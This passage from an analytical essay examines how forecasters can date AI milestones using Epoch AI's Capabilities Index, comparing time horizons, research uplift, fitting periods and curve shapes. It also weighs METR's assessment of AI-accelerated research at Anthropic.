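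The forecast date also depends on the success rate required. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and its 50% horizon was about five and a half times as long. If that ratio holds for stronger models, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 11 points to the ECI needed and delays the date by nine months. A one-year horizon at 80% would then require an ECI of about 203, which the frontier would reach around the end of 2028. A three-year horizon would require about 210, reached in July 2029.

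By August the same forecasters had come to see the horizon as a weak anchor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an automated coder. A team of engineers maintains a system for years rather than working through a queue of separate tasks with clear ends, and the hard part may be knowing which task to do next.

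### Horizons inside AI companies

A computer can check the results of METR's tasks, but not those of most office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from the ECI with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizon was 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam's criticism covers the *AI 2027* scenario and an ECI-based extrapolation posted by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, among others.

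Those ratios are a fair comparison because they use the ECI of the models that the companies were using. Naam also compares the companies with the whole frontier, which gives a larger gap. The frontier ECI implied a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times the observed horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google. These multiples imply observed horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

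A system can complete some tasks that take people days and still fail often on short ones, so the figure of twelve minutes can be consistent with what OpenAI announced in September. In *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), the company said it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figures that Naam used come from a November post by OpenAI under the same main title. In that data, agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours.

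The choice of 80% therefore accounts for some of the gap. If the ratio of 33 also uses OpenAI's 12 minutes, the ECI implied a task length of about 6.6 hours at 80% success. Applying GPT-5's ratio between task lengths at the two success rates would give 36 hours at 50%, which is 12 to 18 times the observed two or three hours. Switching to 50% would therefore cut the gap by about half, but it would still be large.

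Naam's essay takes up three objections.

- **The ECI may be the wrong measure.** The index covers much more than software and research. But when Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra on software engineering alone, it came out only two points below its overall score. Two points change the horizon by a factor of 1.4.
- **Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.** Its published lead is small. Claude Fable 5.2 scores five points more than GPT-6 Astra, worth a factor of about two, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly caught up. Anthropic could have a larger lead in its own research work, but it has not released comparable data, and Naam criticises it for that.
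- **Some of the tasks may be impossible.** This could matter a good deal at 80%. If 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate can't be done by anyone, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With success falling off at longer tasks as it did for GPT-5, that requirement alone would shorten the measured horizon about five and a half times. It would shorten the 50% horizon only about one and a half times, so it can't explain the gap there.

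Even after all these objections, there is probably a real difference between tidy tasks and ordinary research work. OpenAI's results also vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A single horizon averages over these differences. It also depends on what researchers delegate, because people who hand over only the easy jobs will make their agents look better.

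*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates METR's evaluations with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models still did worse where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

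If the gap were a constant 33-fold, a forecaster could account for it with a fixed delay. That gap equals about 23 ECI points, so a milestone defined by real research work would arrive about 19 months later than the same horizon on METR's tasks. With a 41-fold gap, the delay would be 21 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, with OpenAI's internal horizon growing much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If so, the forecaster needs a separate slope for real work, but five months of data from one company is too little to estimate one. Until there is more data, a horizon derived from the ECI is best read as a horizon on well-specified tasks that a computer can check.

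### From index points to research speed

A forecaster can ask how much AI speeds people up instead of how long a task it can do. This speedup factor is called uplift. An uplift of 2 means that a person or a whole research effort gets through work twice as fast with AI as without it.

The August update from Lifland and colleagues contains a simple version that doesn't need an index. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The added part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

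The choice of threshold affects the date less here than it does with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the project's full model, delays the date by only three and a half months. The date depends more on the present uplift, and estimates of that differ widely. A METR study found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff put their own uplift at 4 on average. With the other two estimates unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027, 1.2 gives May 2029 and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

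Forecasters use the index to estimate how fast uplift is growing. Coding uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was above the long-run trend of Anthropic's version of the ECI. Lifland and colleagues corrected for that and got a doubling time of three and a half months.

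In November the project made the index central to one of its methods. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They infer that each recent ECI point has multiplied uplift in software research by a larger factor than earlier points did, and they assume that this factor will keep rising linearly.

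The forecast depends heavily on whether each index point keeps raising uplift by the same percentage. Suppose, as an invented example, that each point now raises uplift by 8%. If that figure stays constant, the next 28 points multiply uplift by 8.6. If it climbs steadily to 16% over those points, they multiply uplift by about 24. The second calculation extrapolates a change in the trend, which is much harder to measure than the trend itself.

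The method gives a date of December 2027 for the superhuman researcher if Anthropic staff's reports of their own uplift are accurate. The date moves to July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, because the same uplift must then have built up over fewer index points. If the ECI is rising at 14 points a year, those dates correspond to scores of about 188 and 183. If that rate has doubled, they correspond to about 203 and 191.

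The project's other methods give similar answers.

| What the forecast extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point, no meaningful automation a year ago | July 2027 |
| Skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
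| Uplift per ECI point, using staff reports | December 2027 |
| Staff-reported uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than six separate forecasts would be, because most of the methods rely on data from one company. Lifland and colleagues name a single report as their biggest influence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted from it most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If that number is too high, most of the dates in the table are too early.

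Making researchers more productive does not speed up progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers still have to wait for results. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stayed the same, making staff 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.34. Speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 would take staff who are 2.6 times as productive.

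Tadepalli argues that computing power for experiments would not have stayed the same, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Some of the acceleration then comes from the extra experiments, and counting this brings AI's share below 50%. If AI accounts for half of a doubling, measured in logarithms, it alone contributes a speed-up of 1.4 instead of 1.7. The present uplift would be lower, the rise per ECI point would be smaller, and both of the project's ECI-based dates would move later.

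Tadepalli also criticizes what people read into the dates, pointing out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Getting there from a superhuman researcher may require data from many other fields, and uplift at an AI company is weak evidence of how long that would take. Research uplift is therefore a poor basis for dating a milestone such as the automation of an accountant's job.

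The two steps also form a loop. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that a higher ECI provides more research labour, which increases total research effort, which raises the ECI again. He thinks the link from ECI to labour is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labour. He is less sure about the link from labour to total effort, because a shortage of computing power could still hold research back.

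The project's full model includes this loop and its simple extrapolations do not, which is one reason the full model gives the earliest date. A forecaster using the ECI must avoid counting the loop twice. If AI is already speeding up research, recent growth in the index includes some of that effect, so raising the growth rate further is justified only for uplift still to come.

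## Choosing which models and which years to fit

The running case assumes growth of 14 points a year. That estimate depends on which models the forecaster fits and when the fitted period starts. Other defensible choices give 6 to 18 points a year, which puts the date for reaching 200 points between 2028 and 2035.

### Frontier models or all releases

Forecasters usually fit trends only to frontier models, partly because other models would distort the trend. In the table of scores Epoch AI published with its September 2026 analysis, the 23 models from the first half of 2023 average 99 points and the 41 from the first half of 2026 average 151, a rise of 17 points a year. The best score in each half-year rose by only 12 points a year. The average rose faster because the 2023 entries include many small open models, one with a score of 54, while the 2026 entries include nothing below 142. A line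 fitted to every model would therefore partly reflect which models Epoch AI had included.

Fitting only frontier models leaves few data points, and tiny score differences determine which models count. GPT-5 Pro qualifies because it scored 0.3 points more than GPT-5. Grok 4 missed by 0.6 points, which is well within the measurement error.

Five of the 13 frontier reasoning models are OpenAI's Pro versions, which spend more computing power on each answer. A forecaster who cares about the models most people use could reasonably leave them out. The ordinary versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 then become record-holders. The fitted growth rate falls from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year, and the line reaches 200 in May 2029 instead of February.

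Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four ways of preparing the data:

- frontier models only;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants;
- the best score available on each day;
- the same daily series, but rising in a straight line from one record to the next.

These versions give different weight to slow periods. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. That year contributes a single point to a fit to frontier models but hundreds to a daily series. The interpolated daily series also stops a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The finding that progress had sped up held in all four versions.

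Another check is to follow one product line, which avoids choosing models by their scores. The seven Claude Opus models in the September table, from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026, gained 16.0 points a year, compared with 15.8 for the frontier models from June 2025 onwards. Selecting record-holders therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the growth rate much, at least over that period.

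### How far back to go

Using models from 2023 onwards, Ho and colleagues estimated growth of 0.55 capability units a year, or about 13 ECI points. When they added older models, the estimate fell to 0.42 units, or 10 points. Its 95% interval, from 0.37 to 0.46, barely overlaps the interval for the main estimate. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty about which period to use.

The main reason to leave out older models is that their scores are unreliable. Few models from before 2023 have enough results, and Epoch AI thought the noisy estimates could mislead people. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index's launch post, Epoch AI explained that nothing technical prevents it from scoring these models. The index already contains old benchmarks such as GSM8K.

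Index scores for older models are noisy, as an earlier trend analysis by Epoch AI shows. To extend the index back to December 2021, Epoch AI accepted older models with only three benchmark scores instead of the usual four. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scored 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122. That 18-point range is equivalent to more than a year of progress at the current rate. The interval for OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, ran from 10 to 119. GPT-5.2's interval in the same dataset was 8 points wide.

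Old models are also less relevant to what developers are doing now. With them included, Ho and colleagues would have forecast about 3.8 capability units, or 177 ECI points, for October 2028. Claude Fable 5.2 came within about three points of that almost two years early.

Ho and colleagues themselves point out that dropping the early data is one more choice the forecaster makes, and that each such choice makes it easier to fit a trend to noise. I would still start no earlier than 2023, because the early scores are too weak to support a conclusion.

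### Why one analysis finds a break in April 2024 and another in September

Most estimates show faster growth after 2024 than before it. They give different dates for the change, largely because they are based on different methods of detecting it.

In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI used the data to choose the date at which the trend changes slope. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 were frontier models, and fitted two straight lines that had to meet. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the meeting point and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. Fitted growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the date was wide, from March 2023 to August 2024.

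For the September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI sorted the models by type instead. It counted everything up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions:

- OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini;
- DeepSeek-R1;
- Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking;
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

It counted every later model as a reasoning model. This is crude, since GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, answers without reasoning at length. But GPT-4.1 scored seven points below the frontier, so misclassifying it doesn't affect the reasoning trend.

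Epoch AI then fitted a separate line to the record-holders in each group. The non-reasoning line runs from March 2023 to February 2025 and rises 6 points a year. The reasoning line starts with o1-mini in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year. The lines overlap for five months, and the fit doesn't require them to meet.

That last difference probably explains most of the gap between April and September. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, so the frontier jumped by nearly five points. A fit whose two segments have to meet can't reproduce a jump, so it approximates one by starting the steep segment early. Extending the reasoning line backwards also puts the change too early, because the line crosses the non-reasoning line in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

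There was also some real progress before September. No model clearly beat GPT-4 for a year, and then the record rose by 3.5 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Still, the April date is not evidence that anything special happened that month.

The jump also inflates the growth rate. In the September table, a line through the frontier models from April 2024 to December 2025 rises 16.0 points a year. If the line starts in September 2024 instead, it rises 13.1 points a year. The first rate is higher because it includes the arrival of reasoning models as part of the yearly growth.

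A single line through the whole period is reasonable for forecasting if developers find something as useful as reasoning every few years, because its slope includes the average effect of such jumps. If reasoning was a one-off, the fit should start after the jump it caused.

Attributing the jump to reasoning alone is a simplification. Epoch AI points out that developers changed several things within a few months. Models began to produce reasoning text, developers relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and models used more computing power to answer each question. The data are not enough to separate these causes.

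The table collects the published growth rates, with capability units converted to ECI points.

| Estimate | Models fitted | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier since 2023 | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier, with older models included | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier since 2023, before and after April 2024 | 8, then 16 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Frontier since December 2021, before and after April 2024 | 8, then 15 |
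| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Non-reasoning frontier | 6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning frontier | 14 |

The rows come from different versions of the index, so differences of a point or so between them mean little. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 152.0 in the data to December 2025 and 153.3 in the September table. The fall from 15 to 14 is therefore not evidence of a slowdown.

### What each period does to the date

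Anyone can refit the September table with ordinary least squares, using each model's release date and central score. The dates below are when the fitted line reaches 200, not projections from the November record of 174.

| Models fitted | Number of models | Points a year | Line reaches 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning frontier, from March 2023 | 10 | 6.4 | March 2035 |
| The same without GPT-4 | 9 | 10.8 | December 2030 |
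| Whole frontier, from March 2023 | 18 | 13.6 | April 2029 |
| Reasoning frontier, from September 2024 (o1-mini) | 13 | 14.2 | February 2029 |
| From December 2024 (o1) | 12 | 13.9 | March 2029 |
| From April 2025 (o3) | 10 | 14.6 | January 2029 |
| From August 2025 (GPT-5) | 8 | 16.7 | September 2028 |
| From October 2025 (GPT-5 Pro) | 7 | 18.3 | June 2028 |
| From November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 6 | 17.4 | July 2028 |

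The 2035 date is a poor choice even for a cautious forecaster, because most of the delay comes from ignoring progress that has already happened. The non-reasoning line stood at about 147 in early December 2026, 27 points below the record. A forecaster who fears that growth will fall back to its old rate of 6.4 points a year should apply that rate to the current record of 174, which gives a date at the end of 2030.

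Even the estimate of 6.4 points a year is uncertain, because it depends heavily on GPT-4. GPT-4 is the first model in the period, almost a year before the next one, so its score strongly affects the slope. The 90% interval for that score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Using the bottom of the interval raises growth to 8.8 points a year, and using the top lowers it to 4.7.

Including the 2024 jump currently makes little difference to the forecast date. Fitting the whole frontier since March 2023 gives April 2029, and fitting only the reasoning models gives February 2029, even though the two fits assume different things about what drives progress.

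The choice within the reasoning period matters more. Starting with GPT-5 instead of o1-mini brings the forecast date forward by five months, but this is weaker evidence that progress sped up in August 2025 than it seems. Scores rose 14.4 points a year across the first five reasoning models, up to June 2025, and 16.7 across the last eight, but only 14.2 across all 13. Both parts are steeper than the whole because the frontier slowed in between, gaining only 3.2 points from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Pro in October, less than half the usual pace. A fit that starts near the end of that slow period includes the recovery from it, which makes the trend steeper.

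The recent fit also uses few models. If the scores are treated as exact, the 90% interval for its growth rate is 14.1 to 19.2 points a year, which just includes the 14.2 from the full series. Removing GPT-5 Pro, which set a record by 0.3 points, lowers the recent estimate from 16.7 to 15.9 and moves the date from September to October 2028. Removing both GPT-5 Pro and o3-pro, which also set a record by a small margin, leaves the full-series estimate at 14.2.

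### Choosing the start date after seeing the data

A forecaster who wanted an early date could start the fit at GPT-5 Pro and report June 2028, while one who wanted a late date could drop o1-mini because it was a small model and report March 2029. Both could give an innocent reason for their choice and publish an error range that leaves out the effect of choosing a different starting point. A forecaster who tries several periods and keeps the one that "looks right" has the same problem, even with no intent to mislead.

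A computer search for the date when progress sped up can also be misled by noise. A line with a bend in the best of 5,000 places will nearly always fit better than a straight one, even if the bend is just noise. Ho and colleagues tested their search on simulated data in which progress never sped up. It still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. On the real data, their search found that growth had risen by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of the doubling they required for a detection.

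So a trend break needs support from outside the index, and the 2024 break has a fair amount. Developers had introduced a new way of training models, and Epoch AI found that METR's time horizons began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. An index that Epoch AI built from mathematics tests also sped up. A fourth measure, built from WeirdML, did not speed up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and WeirdML allows models just five attempts and no outside tools.

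The measures whose growth sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train on the result. For a milestone that involves work a computer can't check, a forecast based on growth since 2024 may give too early a date.

There is less evidence for a break in late 2025. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled is an outside reason to expect faster growth, but it covers only one company and is no particular reason to place the break in August. The steeper recent fits could also mean that the trend curves gradually upwards without a break.

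The best protection is to write down the rule before looking at the growth rates it gives. The rule should specify which models count, where the period starts and what would justify moving the start. "All frontier reasoning models" is a good default, because the start date comes from a change in how developers build models. A fixed window, such as the latest two years, is also a good default if the forecaster doesn't change its length later. Epoch AI similarly chose in advance to judge its curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. It also dropped observations to see whether its rankings changed, and a forecaster can test a forecast date the same way. If removing one model moves the date by months, the period is too short to use alone.

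Once the rule is fixed, new models are a fair test of it. The line through all 13 reasoning models predicts a score of 167.9 for 9 November 2026, compared with 169.8 for the line starting at GPT-5 and 170.9 for the line starting at GPT-5 Pro. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that day. All three predictions were too low, but the steeper lines came closer, which is some support for faster recent growth. Bogaart and colleagues also judged the score to be above the earlier reasoning trend.

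Adding Fable 5.2 to the 13 models raises growth to 15.6 points a year and brings the date forward to October 2028. But this fit mixes scores from before and after Epoch AI's November change of method, and it omits the records set between June and November. Until someone refits the whole series on the new version, I would keep February 2029 as the main estimate from the fitted line and also show September 2028, the date if the recent pace holds.

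## Choosing between a straight line, an accelerating curve and a levelling one

The growth rates compared so far all assume a straight line. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 on 9 November 2026. From that point, a line rising 14 points a year reaches 200 in September 2028, and one rising 28 points a year reaches it in October 2027. The running case starts from early December instead, which moves the first date to October 2028. An accelerating curve could reach 200 even sooner, and a curve that levels off might never reach it.

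### Eight curves tested on the past

In its April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of capability. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics questions and an index built from WeirdML. In the formulas below, y is the measure and t is the time in years since the first model in the data.

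| Curve | Formula | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can jump and change once |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a bend | Can change once |
| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
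| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

A curve with more parameters will usually fit old data better, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted everything after that. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again, to the end of the data. The main score was the typical size of the prediction error over the following six months. Epoch AI also scored predictions for the next release alone and over three, nine and twelve months.

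The reasoning split, which gives reasoning models their own trend, predicted best overall across the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any single measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, however, a single straight line predicted best.

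The best-performing curve benefited somewhat from hindsight. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered, but a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to fit a separate line to them. The three measures that agree also overlap, because the mathematics index uses FrontierMath and the competition paper, which are also part of the ECI.

The study also did not test for a levelling curve, because none of its eight curves has a ceiling and Epoch AI constrained the curved ones to bend upwards. A slowdown could have appeared only as a shallower second line in the reasoning split or the piecewise fit. The results are good evidence that progress since 2023 has not followed a single unchanging line, but they provide no evidence against a plateau after 2026.

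### Why the past does not pick the curve

Suppose the frontier score was growing at 12 points a year in November 2024, and is now 174 and growing at 18 points a year. A quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola can all match those three numbers exactly.

| Curve | November 2024 | May 2027 | Reaches 200 | Reaches 250 | Reaches 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 144.0 | 183.4 | February 2028 | March 2030 | October 2031 |
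| Exponential | 144.4 | 183.5 | February 2028 | November 2029 | March 2031 |
| Hyperbola | 144.6 | 183.5 | February 2028 | September 2029 | October 2030 |

The three curves differ by 0.6 points two years back and by less than 0.2 points six months ahead. The error range on a single model's score can be 8 points wide, so a test that looks six months ahead can't distinguish the curves. The choice of curve hardly matters for a threshold of 200, which all three reach in the same month, but their dates for a threshold of 300 are a year apart.

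The hyperbola has a peculiar property. Solving its formula for the date at which it reaches a threshold y gives

t = t₀ − b/(y − a)

The last term is positive for any threshold above today's score, so the date always falls before t₀. In the example, t₀ is October 2035. A forecaster unsure whether a milestone needs 300 points or 3,000 gets October 2030 for the lower threshold and April 2035 for the higher one. A straight line also gives a date for every threshold, but that date gets later without limit as the threshold rises.

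A hyperbola fitted to an index can support a forecast for the next year or two, but t₀, the date at which it becomes infinite, is close to worthless, though tempting to use for milestones that nobody can place on the index. Small differences in past growth move t₀ by years. If growth two years ago was 12 points a year, t₀ is 2035. If it was 15, t₀ is 2047, and if it was 9, t₀ is 2031. Over the same range, the date for an index score of 200 moves only between December 2027 and March 2028.

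### Detecting a speed-up while it happens

Since the curves look alike until late, a forecaster might watch for a change in slope. Ho and colleagues tested how soon an index would show one. They simulated models whose capability suddenly began to grow faster while benchmarks got harder at a steady pace, then computed the index from the simulated benchmark scores. They fitted two joined lines to the frontier models' index scores and counted the acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by a set factor.

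With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the test detected a doubling in speed within two to three months. Speed-ups of four or eight times took nearly as long to detect. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the speed-up did. Detection took about four times as long when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline. The test was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, which is closer to one company pulling ahead.

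This faster detection comes with a 38% false alarm rate. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that growth has doubled, and the test never misses a real doubling, a detection raises that chance to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%, so growth has probably still not doubled. A forecaster who started at 50% would move to 72%. Further evidence has to come from outside the index, for instance from inside the companies.

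### The case that growth is still rising

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for that evidence, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

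METR estimates that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main public support for this estimate is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as steeply since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

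When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. For a forecast of the overall frontier, 1.4 is arguably more relevant, because the date depends on whichever company reaches the milestone first.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

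Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and its redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its top-level conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, and that one METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The estimate deserves weight because it comes from people who saw the data, but less than a result anyone could reproduce.

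Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace. Including unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks after the first Mythos model gave a ratio of 1.69. On that reading, part of the apparent doubling in growth is a one-time gain. At 1.65 times 14 points a year, the frontier would reach 200 in late December 2027, about two months later than with a full doubling.

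Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, has a section on the model's ECI trajectory. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Its internal index covers around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

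*Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reports a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic put the split. If the 14 points a year in the running case were multiplied by those ratios, the index would reach 200 in November 2027 at the lower ratio or April 2027 at the higher one. Anthropic traced the gains to advances made by human researchers and concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration. The ratio also measures only past progress.

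By August, Anthropic was closer to its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it considered it plausible that the overall figure did exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expects from future models more than what it has observed.

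### Would a doubled pace keep rising?

Even if growth has doubled, the forecaster has to choose between a steeper straight line and a curve that keeps steepening. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a reason to doubt that the steeper line is the default. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. The human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour just to hold the doubled pace.

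Progress keeps accelerating if AI's contribution grows faster than that, and drops back if it grows more slowly. For progress to hold at 28 points a year, the extra labour would have to keep offsetting the extra difficulty. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it is natural to expect better AI to speed up researchers further, and calculates by simple extrapolation that this would lead to superintelligence within a year.

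Davidson concludes only that a doubling that came from labour, without running into a shortage of computing power, rules out the strongest claims that experiments are already the bottleneck. A shortage could still occur later. Some algorithms may also be useful or discoverable only at larger scales of training, in which case extra researchers can't substitute for larger training runs. The feedback loop could therefore still be too weak to keep steepening the curve.

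### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* is the clearest attempt to fit a levelling curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They fitted

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and the two δ values set the position and steepness of the S-shaped curve. The inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, came out at 6 June 2025. METR had discussed a similar curve and put the inflection far in the future.

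Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the most recent models dominate the fit, because a small percentage error on a two-hour horizon is larger in minutes than GPT-2's entire horizon. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they say the comparison is unfair. They also scored the curves on the same data they had fitted.

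Later measurements soon exceeded this first curve's ceiling. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this curve places in June 2025. METR measured horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so a curve passing near those values in June would have a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. METR later estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours.

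Ge and colleagues also had a more interesting model. It treats a language model's basic ability and its reasoning as two technologies that multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each technology follows its own S-curve. The fit places the inflection point for basic ability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

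Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points can produce rapid growth that continues until the last inflection and then stops. A long exponential trend may therefore consist of separate breakthroughs, each levelling off as the next takes over. Forecasters who extend the trend are assuming that another breakthrough is coming, which they can't tell from past data.

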